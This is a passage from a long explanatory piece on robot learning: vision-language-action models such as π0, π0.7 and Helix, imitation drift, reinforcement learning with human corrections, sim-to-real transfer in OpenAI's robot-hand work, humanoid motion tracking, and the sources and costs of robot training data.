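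The ten passes take little time because only a small part of the model repeats them. π0 consists of a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and an *action expert*, a network with 300 million parameters that generates the movements. On a consumer graphics card, one chunk takes 73 milliseconds. Converting three camera images into vectors takes 14 of these, running the large network over the images and the instruction takes 32, and all ten passes through the action expert take 27. If the model runs on a computer off the robot, the Wi-Fi link adds 13 milliseconds.

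A robot that stopped during each calculation would move in jerks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model handles the delay. The robot keeps carrying out the old chunk while the model computes the next one. The model receives the remaining old actions as input, so the new movement continues smoothly from them. In training, the researchers simulated delays of up to 12 actions, or 240 milliseconds at 50 commands a second. They also cut the number of flow steps from ten to five.

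### Why the brain runs at two speeds

A large network can work out that "the desert item" means a toy cactus, but each pass is slow. A small network is fast but has much less general knowledge. Figure, a humanoid robot maker that once worked with OpenAI, combined the two in Helix, which it announced in February 2025.

According to Figure's *Helix*, the slow part is a vision-language network with 7 billion parameters that updates 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses the camera images, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the spoken or written instruction into a single vector. The fast part, a motor network with 80 million parameters, receives that vector and its own copy of the images and positions. It outputs 200 commands a second for 35 degrees of freedom in the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

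Dividing the rates gives the number of motor commands for each update of the slow network:

200 / 9 ≈ 22 and 200 / 7 ≈ 29

So the fast network issues 22 to 29 commands with the same vector. The fast network can adjust the reach using newer readings if someone nudges the plate during that time, but a request for the other plate has to wait for the slow network's next update, which takes roughly an eighth of a second.

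π0 also issues 25 commands for each pass of its large network, which is about the same number. The difference is what happens in between. π0 fixes all 25 in advance, whereas Helix computes each one from the latest observation. That should make Helix better at catching a slipping mug, although robot cameras commonly deliver only 30 to 60 images a second, so many of the 200 commands probably rely on an image that the network has already processed.

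Figure trains the two networks together. When the motor network outputs a wrong command, the training procedure traces the error back through the vector and adjusts the slow network as well, so the vector comes to contain the information the motor network needs to output correct commands. Figure also builds the delay between the two networks into the training examples, because the vector is always slightly out of date on the robot.

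Physical Intelligence made the opposite choice in its recent models. The action expert's errors adjust only the action expert, and the vision-language network learns from the tokenized movements. Helix and π0.7 differ in too many other ways for their results to show which choice is better.

Helix also doesn't use flow matching. It outputs a single answer and learns by ordinary regression, which in principle exposes it to the problem with the vase. This may work anyway because its training data, about 500 hours of teleoperation, was high-quality and perhaps quite uniform. Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of small household objects that were not in the training data. But it gives no success rate, so the result shows that the robots can pick up a wide range of objects but gives little indication of how often they drop one.

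Other companies have adopted the same split. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's open model for humanoids, in which a vision-language module interprets the scene and a second network uses diffusion to generate the movements. Figure has since added a third layer. According to a summary of *Introducing Helix 02*, a network with only 10 million parameters sits below the motor network and sends the actuators 1,000 commands a second to control balance and contact.

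### Why copied movements drift

Helix and π0 both learn by imitation. People teleoperate robots through a task, and training adjusts the policy to output the actions the person took in each situation. This method is weak when the robot gets into a situation that the person never encountered.

Suppose the gripper comes down 5 millimeters left of where any demonstrator held it. The camera image differs slightly from the training images, so the next action is a little worse, and the image after that differs even more. Eventually a finger pushes the fork across the table. The demonstrators rarely pushed a fork by accident, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do next.

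A simple model shows how quickly this adds up. Let ε be the chance that a decision takes the robot into unfamiliar territory, and suppose that every later decision is then wrong. Over a task of T decisions, the expected number of wrong decisions is approximately

ε·T² / 2

as long as ε·T is small. If the robot could always recover at once, the number would be only ε·T. With ε = 0.001 and 100 decisions, which is 50 seconds of work at two chunks a second, the robot makes about 5 wrong decisions without recovery and 0.1 with it. With 200 decisions, the figures are about 19 and 0.2. Doubling the length of the task thus nearly quadruples the damage. Real policies do recover from some mistakes, so this is a worst case, but it explains why a policy that picks up a fork reliably may still fail to clear a table.

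One remedy is to include mistakes in the training data. Black and colleagues trained π0 in two stages, first on a large and uneven collection of robot recordings, and then on a smaller set of clean demonstrations of the task. Clean demonstrations alone produced a brittle policy that did not reliably recover from its errors. Training in both stages usually worked best, and π0 earned more than half the available points on every one of its long tasks, which included packing eggs into a carton and assembling a cardboard box. Each score is an average of only ten trials, and half the points can mean that the robot got halfway through the task.

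### Corrections and practice

Even if a policy trained by imitation never drifted, it could at best match the people who gave the demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, tried to overcome both the drift and this limit by letting the robots practice. They had a version of π0.6, Physical Intelligence's model of late 2025, attempt a task many times on real robots. In some attempts, an expert watched and took over by teleoperation when the robot was going wrong.

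The corrections address drift directly because they start where the policy's own errors have led the robot and show how to recover. However, taking over mid-movement is disruptive, and even experts do it inconsistently. Corrections remove large mistakes well but do little to make the robot faster or smoother.

Amin and colleagues did this with *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. The robot loses 1 point at every time step, plus a large penalty if it fails the task. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the images how many more points the robot will lose. In a successful attempt, this equals the number of steps left.

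The value function makes it possible to judge single movements within a long attempt. The *advantage* of a movement that takes N steps is

advantage = −N + V(after) − V(before)

where V is the value function's estimate. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the estimate is −400. Fifty steps later it is −320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, so this movement did the work of 80 average steps in 50. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the estimate had gone to −420, the advantage would have been −70.

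Training then uses all the attempts, including the failures, and labels each movement positive or negative depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. Corrections by a person always get the positive label. The policy thereby learns what good and bad movements look like in the same situation. When it runs on the robot, its input always includes the positive label. With the same practice data, robots trained this way folded far more clothes per hour than robots trained with two established reinforcement learning methods.

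The researchers repeated the cycle of practice and training, and measured the result on several tasks:

| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round, 50% more items per hour after two |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour, about 90% success at the folding and labeling stages |
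| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

The T-shirt with the collar is the clearest test of whether practice can remove a specific fault. The researchers laid the shirt out in a position where the earlier policy often misfolded it, and reinforcement learning alone almost eliminated the error. Output on the box task fell after the first round before it rose, so progress isn't always steady. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time.

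The gains were largest on the two hardest tasks, making espresso on a professional machine and folding many kinds of clothes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. The baseline policy had already trained on demonstrations of the task, so the improvement comes from experience on the robot. Success rates were at least 90% on everything except the varied laundry, where the researchers measured button-up shirts, one of the most difficult items.

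Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are evidence of endurance, but they don't show that every cup was good.

The method still takes a lot of human work, because people have to judge each attempt, provide the corrections and put everything back for the next try. That is tolerable for a shirt, but a robot that has to learn thousands of household tasks would need either an enormous staff or a policy that can apply what it has learned to new tasks.

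### New kitchens, new robots and new tasks

π0.7 is Physical Intelligence's attempt at such a policy. It has about 5 billion parameters and learns from good demonstrations, poor ones, failures and the practice attempts of earlier models, including the espresso and laundry specialists. To keep the model from copying the bad examples, Ai and colleagues attach a description to each one, with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a note of whether the robot made a mistake. On the robot, the input always specifies top quality, high speed and no mistakes.

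The researchers tested this on laundry data sorted by quality. They trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without the descriptions. Adding more but worse data could harm the policy when it was trained without the descriptions, but the policy kept improving when they were included. The full model, a single network, matched the specialists on espresso, boxes and laundry, and it finished more boxes and varied laundry per hour than they did.

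Ai and colleagues tested robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave the robots a sequence of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying up, opening furniture and wiping up spills, and measured the share of instructions followed correctly. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. However, this measure can make a robot look better at finishing whole jobs than it is. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete six in a row only 53% of the time, if its misses were independent.

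Imitation can also teach a policy to ignore its instructions. In the training data, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in the dish tub, so a policy could learn to do this whatever the request was. When the researchers asked for rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, earlier models struggled and π0.7 did significantly better. Another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the refrigerator, worked only when the researchers added a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next. This one generates images of what the cameras should show a few seconds later if the robot succeeds, and the policy receives them as a target.

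In the most interesting experiment for the question of brain and body, π0.7 controlled a pair of large industrial arms, the UR5e. It folded shirts in 80% of attempts, although all of the laundry data came from smaller, lighter robots. It approached the cloth from straight above, which suited the longer arms, whereas people driving the smaller robots often tilted the gripper.

Ai and colleagues then asked ten people to do the same by teleoperation. They were among the company's most experienced operators, averaging 375 hours each, but had never folded a shirt with this robot. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, about as often as the policy, and on average got slightly further through the task (90.9% against 85.6%). Because the people used the same arms as the policy, this comparison can help separate faults in the brain from faults in the body. If the people failed because of the clumsy arms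 or the remote controls, better software would not have removed all of the robot's failures either. However, these were the people's first attempts, and they would probably have improved with practice.

For entirely new tasks, π0.7 often lacked only the sequence of instructions. It could press the plunger of a French press or wipe a pair of headphones without any robot data for those tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, since that takes up to five minutes and has several stages. But it could when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The researchers then used the recorded instructions to train an automatic planner, without recording any new movements, and across five tasks the robot performed nearly as well with the planner as with the live coach.

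This fits the evidence from Google's planner, which improved results even when a skilled person carried out its instructions. Movement and planning are hard to grade separately because a good instruction makes the movement easier. In Black and colleagues' earlier tests, π0 also improved significantly with step-by-step commands from a human expert, but less with commands from an automatic planner.

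Ai and colleagues say success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60–80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They add that with so much data, it is hard to tell which tasks are really new. The rates also depend heavily on who sets the tasks. On RoboDojo, π0.5 alone failed nearly every attempt.

Since October, outside companies have been able to try the approach. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload their own recordings, adapt the company's latest model, and run it over the internet. After four days of using the service, one customer, Almond, had its two-armed robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly. Another customer uses a model on a wheel loader that scoops up material and fills a truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence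 publishes no success rates, so the examples mainly show how many kinds of machine the same method can control.

The announcement gives more detail on how the customers got there. The failures varied, from an inside-out garment to an ingredient that fell off the scoop, but the fix was always to collect demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to decide what to record next. General models have reduced the work needed for each new job but have not eliminated it. Some customers also had network problems. Even a policy that tolerates a delay of 240 milliseconds needs the next chunk to arrive before the robot finishes the last one.

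Researchers disagree somewhat about where robots should practice. Amin and colleagues used real robots, and Ai and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning on new tasks as a next step for π0.7. Vedder, a co-author of the π0.7 work, expects robotics to develop as language models did, with imitation on a very large scale followed by reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation (*The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*). Resetting a simulated shirt takes no human effort, so simulation would remove much of the labor from Amin and colleagues' method, provided that what the policy learns there also works on real cloth.

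## Balance and grip learned in simulation

Training in simulation already works for balance. The networks that keep many of today's humanoids upright learned from simulated falls, and engineers copied them to real robots with no further training. Grip has been much harder to learn this way, as OpenAI found earlier than most.

### Why balance can't wait

A standing robot is an upside-down pendulum. If its center of mass is h meters above its ankles and nothing corrects a small lean θ, the lean after t seconds is

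θ(t) = θ(0) · cosh(t·√(g/h))

where g is gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With h = 0.7 meters, a lean of 1 degree becomes 3.3 degrees in half a second and about 21 degrees in a full second. π0 and GPT-6 Astra respond much too slowly to keep a robot on its feet. In 20 milliseconds, however, the lean grows by only 0.3%. A policy that runs 50 times a second therefore has many chances to correct it.

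A motor controller turns each of the policy's target angles into torque, or turning force:

torque = kp · (target − angle) − kd · speed

The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second acts like a brake. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA balance policy that runs 50 times a second and sends motor commands 500 times a second.

A policy can use the same formula to control force. Suppose a fingertip 5 centimeters from its joint has to press on the full mug with 3.9 newtons, and kp is 2 newton-meters per radian. The joint needs a torque of about 0.2 newton-meters, so the policy has to set a target about 0.1 radians (5.6 degrees) past the mug's surface. The mug stops the finger before it reaches the target, and the remaining error produces the grip.

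In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) made the springs in their humanoid controller fairly soft and treated the targets as a way to produce torque, not as positions the joints had to reach. Stiff springs follow a movement more exactly in simulation, but on a real robot they amplify sensor noise and absorb less shock on landing.

### Trial and error in a simulator

To use reinforcement learning, engineers have to define what the policy receives, what it can do, and what earns a reward. Liao and colleagues' policy receives the angle and speed of every joint, the motion of the robot's body, its own last action, and the pose it should be in according to a recording of a person. It gets no camera images. Its action is the list of target angles, and its reward is mostly the sum of four terms of the form

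r = exp(−e / σ²)

Here e is the average squared error over selected parts of the body, and σ sets how much error is tolerable. The four terms cover position, orientation, speed and rotation speed. If σ is 0.3 meters, the position term is 0.89 when every part is 10 centimeters out of place and 0.06 when every part is 50 centimeters out of place. The robot loses points for jerky commands, for bending a joint too close to its limit, and for hitting itself.

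At first the network's outputs are nearly random and the simulated robot falls over at once. An attempt ends when the robot falls or strays too far from the recording, and the next one starts at another point in the movement. Liao and colleagues' program more often picks starting points that lead to failures, so a robot learning a cartwheel doesn't spend most of its practice on the walk before it.

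The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It compares each action's result with the estimate of a value function, much like the one in the shirt-folding example, and makes the better-than-expected actions a little more likely. PPO limits the size of each change so that a few lucky attempts can't ruin a working policy. Engineers discard the value function after training, so it can use exact information that only the simulator has, such as the robot's true speed.

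Each change improves the policy only slightly, so the method needs an enormous number of attempts. For its first robot-hand project, OpenAI used 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors to collect about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours, according to its *Learning Dexterity*. Figure trains its balance layer in more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. Even if each ran only at real-time speed, together they would collect a year of experience in under three minutes.

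### When the simulator is wrong

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. The loss can be severe. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a vision network on computer-generated images to estimate which way a Rubik's Cube was turned. Its estimates were off by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, which is about as bad as random guessing.

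The remedy was *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulation so widely that real conditions fall within its range. When the researchers varied the lighting, materials and camera positions, the network's error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images. That was slightly worse in simulation than without randomization, but much better on real images.

The same method works for physics. At the start of each attempt, the simulator draws a set of properties ξ, such as friction and mass, from a distribution p(ξ). Training then looks for the policy π with the highest

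average over ξ of (total reward of π in a simulation with properties ξ)

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used these ranges for OpenAI's robot hand, among others:

| Property | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Mass of the object and of the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 |
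| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3 |

They also added delays, sensor noise, slack in the motors and small random pushes.

Varying the mug's friction and mass across their ranges changes the required grip from 3.9 newtons to anything between 1.5 and 8.4. A policy trained only on the middle values would drop a heavy, slippery mug. One trained on the whole range could always squeeze with 8.4 newtons, which would crush a paper cup, or it could start gently and adjust its grip in response to what happens.

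The policy needs a memory to adjust, so Andrychowicz and colleagues used a network with one. After 5 seconds of simulated handling, they could tell from the memory's contents 80% of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy with memory turned a block a median of 13 times in a row, compared with about 3 for policies without it.

Randomization makes training much slower. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience with fixed properties and about 100 years with varied ones. The range of variation is also hard to choose. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a narrow range can miss the real conditions, an overly broad one wastes the network's capacity, and neither covers contact effects that the simulator doesn't model.

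### OpenAI's hand turns a block

OpenAI used a commercial five-fingered hand, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 degrees of freedom and moves its joints with tendons. In the 2018 experiment, the hand had to turn a block on its palm to one requested orientation after another until it had reached 50 orientations or failed. The reward at each step was the reduction in the remaining angle, plus 5 points for reaching the goal and minus 20 for dropping the block.

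In simulation, the policy completed a median of 50 turns, the maximum possible. On the real hand the median was 13, with ten trials ranging from 1 to 50. Training without any randomization reduced the real-hand median to 0. Leaving out only the varied physics, or only the delays and other added effects, reduced it from 13 to 2. Most of the policy's ability to work on a real robot therefore came from the deliberate variation in training, though even with it the policy did much worse on the real hand than in simulation.

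Other shapes were harder. The median for an eight-sided prism was 5, after additional training on that shape. The hand never managed more than a few turns in a row with a ball, perhaps because the researchers had not varied any of the properties that govern rolling.

Some failures involved both the brain and the body. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and the joint that tilts the wrist was also the part that broke most often. When the researchers locked that joint and adapted the policy, the median rose to 28.5 successful rotations in a row. In other trials, an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. Andrychowicz and colleagues name hardware breakage as one of the project's main challenges.

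### The Rubik's Cube

In the 2019 experiment, standard software, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out how to solve the cube. The neural network only handled the cube, turning the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The Rubik's Cube is still a severe test of handling. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube after creating* that rotating the parts of a cube is much harder than rotating the whole cube. A face also locks if a neighboring face is out of line. Akkaya and colleagues simulated the cube as 26 rigid pieces and made little effort to match the friction between them to that of a real cube.

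They relied instead on *automatic domain randomization*. Training begins with a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. The program repeatedly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well enough and narrows if it does badly. The conditions thus get harder as the policy improves, and nobody has to choose the ranges by hand.

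Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

For the tests, the researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up correctly. The scramble took 43 steps: 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Each policy had ten trials:

| Training and sensing | Average steps completed | Reached 22 steps | Reached all 43 steps |
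|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, cube with sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks, cube with sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months, cube with sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, ordinary cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube* reports that a robot hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for a maximally difficult scramble. The 60% figure is for a scramble that needs only 15 quarter turns, and for a modified cube that transmitted the angles of its faces by Bluetooth. An ordinary scramble needs between 15 and 26 turns, so its success rate was probably between the two figures. The hand never completed the full sequence using cameras alone.

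Individual steps were much more reliable than the overall success rates suggest. If every step were equally likely to fail, a 60% chance of finishing 22 steps would require a 97.7% success rate per step, and a 20% chance of finishing 43 steps would require 96.3%.

The policy also recovered from many of its mistakes. If it turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and carried on, and if the cube slipped, it rearranged its fingers and tried again. It could complete several steps when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, although it had never trained for either. The trials ended when the hand dropped the cube or got stuck for too long.

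A policy can depend closely on the particular machine it runs on. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy after changing the hand and its surroundings, its median fell from 13 turns of the block to 2. Their best policy with automatic ranges reached a median of 42 on the same task. They had also changed the hand to reduce strain on its tendons, and the finger tendons then lasted roughly five to ten times longer.

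These experiments fit poorly with Altman's later lesson that intelligence had to come first. Free software already handled the part of the task that looks like thinking, which was choosing the moves for the cube. The hand needed better sensing, a more reliable grip and a sturdier body. A more capable general model might have helped with a wider range of jobs, but it could hardly have chosen better moves.

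### From walking to cartwheels

Engineers used to design a separate reward for each skill, such as walking forward or getting up from the floor. Many now use *motion tracking*, in which they record people moving, adapt the recordings to the robot's proportions, and reward the policy for following them. Every frame provides a target, so the same reward works for a walk, a dance or a fall to the knees.

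Liao and colleagues used the same settings to train policies for cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins, and ran them on a real humanoid. They randomized only the ground friction, small errors in joint calibration, and the torso's center of mass. They also pushed the simulated robot during training.

Luo and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale. They started with about 700 hours of recorded human movement and kept 611 after removing motions the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting. They then trained a 42-million-parameter network on this data for a week, using 128 graphics processors. When a real Unitree G1 had one attempt at each of 124 movements, it completed 123, compared with all 124 in simulation.

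Success here meant that the height of the pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 centimeters of the recording, which is close to a test of staying upright. On kinds of movement missing from the training data, the failure rate in simulation fell from 2.0% for the smallest network to 0.4% for the largest. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) also reports steady gains from more recordings and larger models.

The method is also used beyond one company's laboratory. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) released an open-source version in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* and ran its policies on a real G1 without further training.

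According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure also trained the balance layer it added to Helix entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and the layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier controller that ran on ten robots with no adjustments for the differences between them.

The layer above sends targets for the whole body, including the legs, and the balance layer follows them while keeping the robot upright. This matters because lifting a pan shifts the robot's weight, and taking a step changes what its arms can reach. Some researchers train a policy to handle such loads. *HuMiT* (2026), for example, varies the mass of the hands more than that of other parts in simulation, to imitate carrying small objects.

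Figure demonstrated the combined system by having a robot unload and reload a dishwasher. The robot performed 61 actions in four minutes, including closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure did not give an error rate or the number of attempts. The video is good evidence that the layers can work together, but it doesn't show how often they do.

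Luo and colleagues do give success rates for a similar arrangement. They used NVIDIA's action model GR00T N1.5 to direct their balance policy and tested it on five kinds of task, with 10 to 20 trials for each task or object. The average success rate was 75%. The robot put an apple on a plate in 90% of trials, but succeeded in only 60% when it had to pick up a soda can, walk to a trash can, open the lid with a foot pedal and throw the can in. Since the same balance policy failed on only one of 124 recorded movements, most of these failures probably began in GR00T N1.5 or in the contact with the objects.

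### Why handling lags behind

A floor is hard and usually flat, and a walking robot touches it with only two feet. Its designers can account for most of what they don't know by varying a few numbers in the simulation, such as friction and mass. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "sweet spot" for training in simulation and argues that nobody has found one for handling objects.

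The physics is a large part of the reason. Most simulators treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains that, to limit computation, they leave out or simplify soft materials, friction that changes, and contact at many points at once. A fingertip holding a wet sponge involves all three.

Randomization does not fix this, because it varies the model's parameters without changing the model itself. If the simulator treats a sponge as rigid, varying its friction will not make it squeezable. Even with rigid objects, success can depend on details that no single parameter describes. *ConCent* (2026) argues that tasks such as inserting a part depend on exactly where and when surfaces meet, and on how the part moves as a result.

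Cloth is even harder to simulate. *SimWeaver* (2026) compares simulators on garment handling. In one, the cloth became unstable and the robot could not grasp it. In another, cloth and rigid parts passed through each other. A policy trained under those conditions may learn movements that are impossible with a real shirt.

Walking also tolerates more error than gripping. A robot can usually stay upright if its foot lands 5 centimeters off, but a hand that far off will miss the handle of a mug. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the average position error of the upper body was almost the same in simulation as in reality (21.8 against 22.2 millimeters). The error of the feet, where the robot touches the ground, rose from 29.0 millimeters in simulation to 53.7 in reality.

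The motors also contribute. Many humanoids' legs have low gear ratios, which are fairly easy to simulate, while the fingers of the G1's hand have high ones. Gearing multiplies the inertia a motor adds to a joint by the square of the gear ratio, which is 100 for a ratio of 10 and 10,000 for a ratio of 100. Gears also add friction and slack. Before their policy could use the fingers, Xue and colleagues had to record the real ones moving and adjust the simulated ones to match. Walking software may have advanced so quickly partly because the legs' design suited it.

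Handling can still work after training in simulation if the task is narrow and the objects are rigid. Xue and colleagues trained a G1 to walk between two tables, put down one object, grasp another and turn around. They used an existing balance policy and trained the rest in simulation, with starting positions taken from 200 human demonstrations. Without the demonstrations, the success rate in simulation stayed below 10%.

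On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials, with an average cycle of 20.2 seconds. A person with more than 1,000 hours of practice operating the G1 remotely succeeded every time, with an average of 21.4 seconds, and a beginner succeeded 73% of the time. Both people used the same robot and the same balance policy. The body was therefore good enough for this task, and the policy's five failures were most likely due to the brain.

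Researchers are also narrowing the gap between simulation and reality for touch and force. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning in simulation as the main method for turning objects within a hand, which is hard to demonstrate by teleoperation. It credits recent work with the first policy trained in simulation that could hold a requested grip force on a real hand without further training. That work needed a fast simulation of touch sensors and careful calibration of the torque the motors produce for a given current.

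Xue and colleagues doubt that such efforts will soon produce a robot that can handle anything. They think engineers can simulate rice, noodles or an oily pan by tuning the materials for each case, but a home contains thousands of such cases, and each chore also needs its own reward. They report that a few days of good teleoperation data can often beat months of work on a simulation, because the person operating the robot shows it what counts as success.

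## Where robot training data comes from

If a few days of teleoperation can beat months of work on a simulation, the obvious plan is to record far more teleoperation, but the amount needed makes this difficult. People usually say the robot brain is hard because data is scarce, and the scarcity was one of OpenAI's reasons for closing its first robotics team.

Language models had no such shortage. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that any passage of text is already a training example. A program shows the model part of the passage, has it predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with the original. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good text exist.

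Each training example for a robot has to pair camera images with the movement every joint made next. For delicate work, it should also include how hard the fingers pressed. People don't record this data when they do everyday tasks such as washing dishes, so someone has to create the recordings. The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, contains only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*.

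### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial for the journal Science Robotics, UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, he writes, a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect.

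Goldberg takes the conversion from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A similar figure follows for text alone. Assume 15 trillion tokens (roughly what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024), 0.75 words per token, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

15 trillion × 0.75 / 250 = 45 billion minutes = 750 million hours

That is about 86,000 years of reading without a break. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 16 hours a day on 300 days a year:

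1,000 × 16 × 300 = 4.8 million hours a year

This fleet would need 156 years to record 750 million hours, and a fleet ten times larger would need about 16. The 100,000-year figure therefore holds only if nobody ever collects data faster than in 2025.

They also depend on the choice of language model. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 15 million hours by the same arithmetic. The 1,000 robots would record that in just over three years. GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, but it was good enough to sell.

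A more basic objection is that an hour of reading and an hour of movement are not comparable. At 250 words a minute, an hour of reading covers 20,000 tokens. A robot that records 18 joint values 50 times a second produces 3.2 million numbers in an hour, plus the video. Most of those numbers barely differ from those recorded a fiftieth of a second earlier, so they contain much less information than the count suggests. Nobody knows how many hours of movement are equivalent to an hour of reading.

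People also learn to handle objects with far less practice. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, a tiny fraction of 750 million hours. Evolution gave that person a head start, but a robot policy built on a vision-language model has one too. Goldberg's comparison is good evidence that no ready-made stock of robot data exists, but weak evidence of how much data robots need.

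### Driving the robot

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot while a computer records its joint angles and camera images. This produces the data that most closely matches the robot, because the recording contains only movements that the robot can make.

The main drawback is cost, because every hour of data requires both a robot and a person. In July 2026, Figure advertised for people in Los Angeles to wear sensors and guide robots through movements for $62,400 a year, or $30 an hour for a 40-hour week (*Helix Data Creator*, 2026). At this rate, 750 million hours would cost $22.5 billion in wages alone.

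The work is also monotonous. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Potter says only a fraction of what operators record is useful.

Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches. The startup Generalist AI adds in *GEN-1* that delays and a poor view make operators' movements slower and less fluid, and that a policy copying them will be slow as well. Yan argues in *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* that the data also lacks variety, because almost every hour comes from similar robots in the same labs and industrial settings. More hours from those settings do little to prepare a robot for an unfamiliar kitchen.

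### Gloves and hand-held grippers

A company can record training data without a robot by having a person do the task while wearing a glove or holding a gripper shaped like the robot's hand. The device records its path through the room, how far the fingers close, and usually camera footage. Software then calculates which joint angles would move the robot's hand along the same path.

The person feels the contact and can work at normal speed, although the recording includes force only if the device has sensors for it. Because the rest of the robot is missing, someone wearing a glove may lean over a sink to reach a fork that the robot's arm can't reach.

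Sunday Robotics built its household robot, Memo, around this method. Its founders, Tony Zhao and Cheng Chi, had done academic research on two low-cost ways to collect data: ALOHA, a teleoperation system, and UMI, a hand-held gripper. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at Memo's launch that Sunday had used its Skill Capture Glove to record about 10 million household routines in more than 500 homes. That averages up to 20,000 routines per home, so a "routine" is probably a short action, such as putting away a plate, rather than a whole chore. Sunday's total is therefore hard to compare with datasets that companies measure in hours.

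Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation* says that a glove and camera kit costs $400 and that Sunday converts human motions into robot movements at about 90% fidelity. The fidelity figure could mean that 90% of the recordings are usable, which would be excellent at that price. It could also mean that each movement is slightly wrong, and those errors may matter a great deal when a robot is inserting a plug.

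Generalist has collected more than half a million hours of recordings, mainly with devices that *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers. The company pretrains its models on these recordings without any robot data. It then adds about one hour of robot data for each task, and the model has to learn the task and the robot's body from that data at the same time.

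### Video of people at work

Recording ordinary video requires only a camera. To turn the video into training data, software has to find the hands and objects in each frame, estimate their positions in three dimensions, and convert the hand's path into one the robot can follow. Fingers are often hidden behind the object they hold, and cameras don't measure how hard the fingers press.

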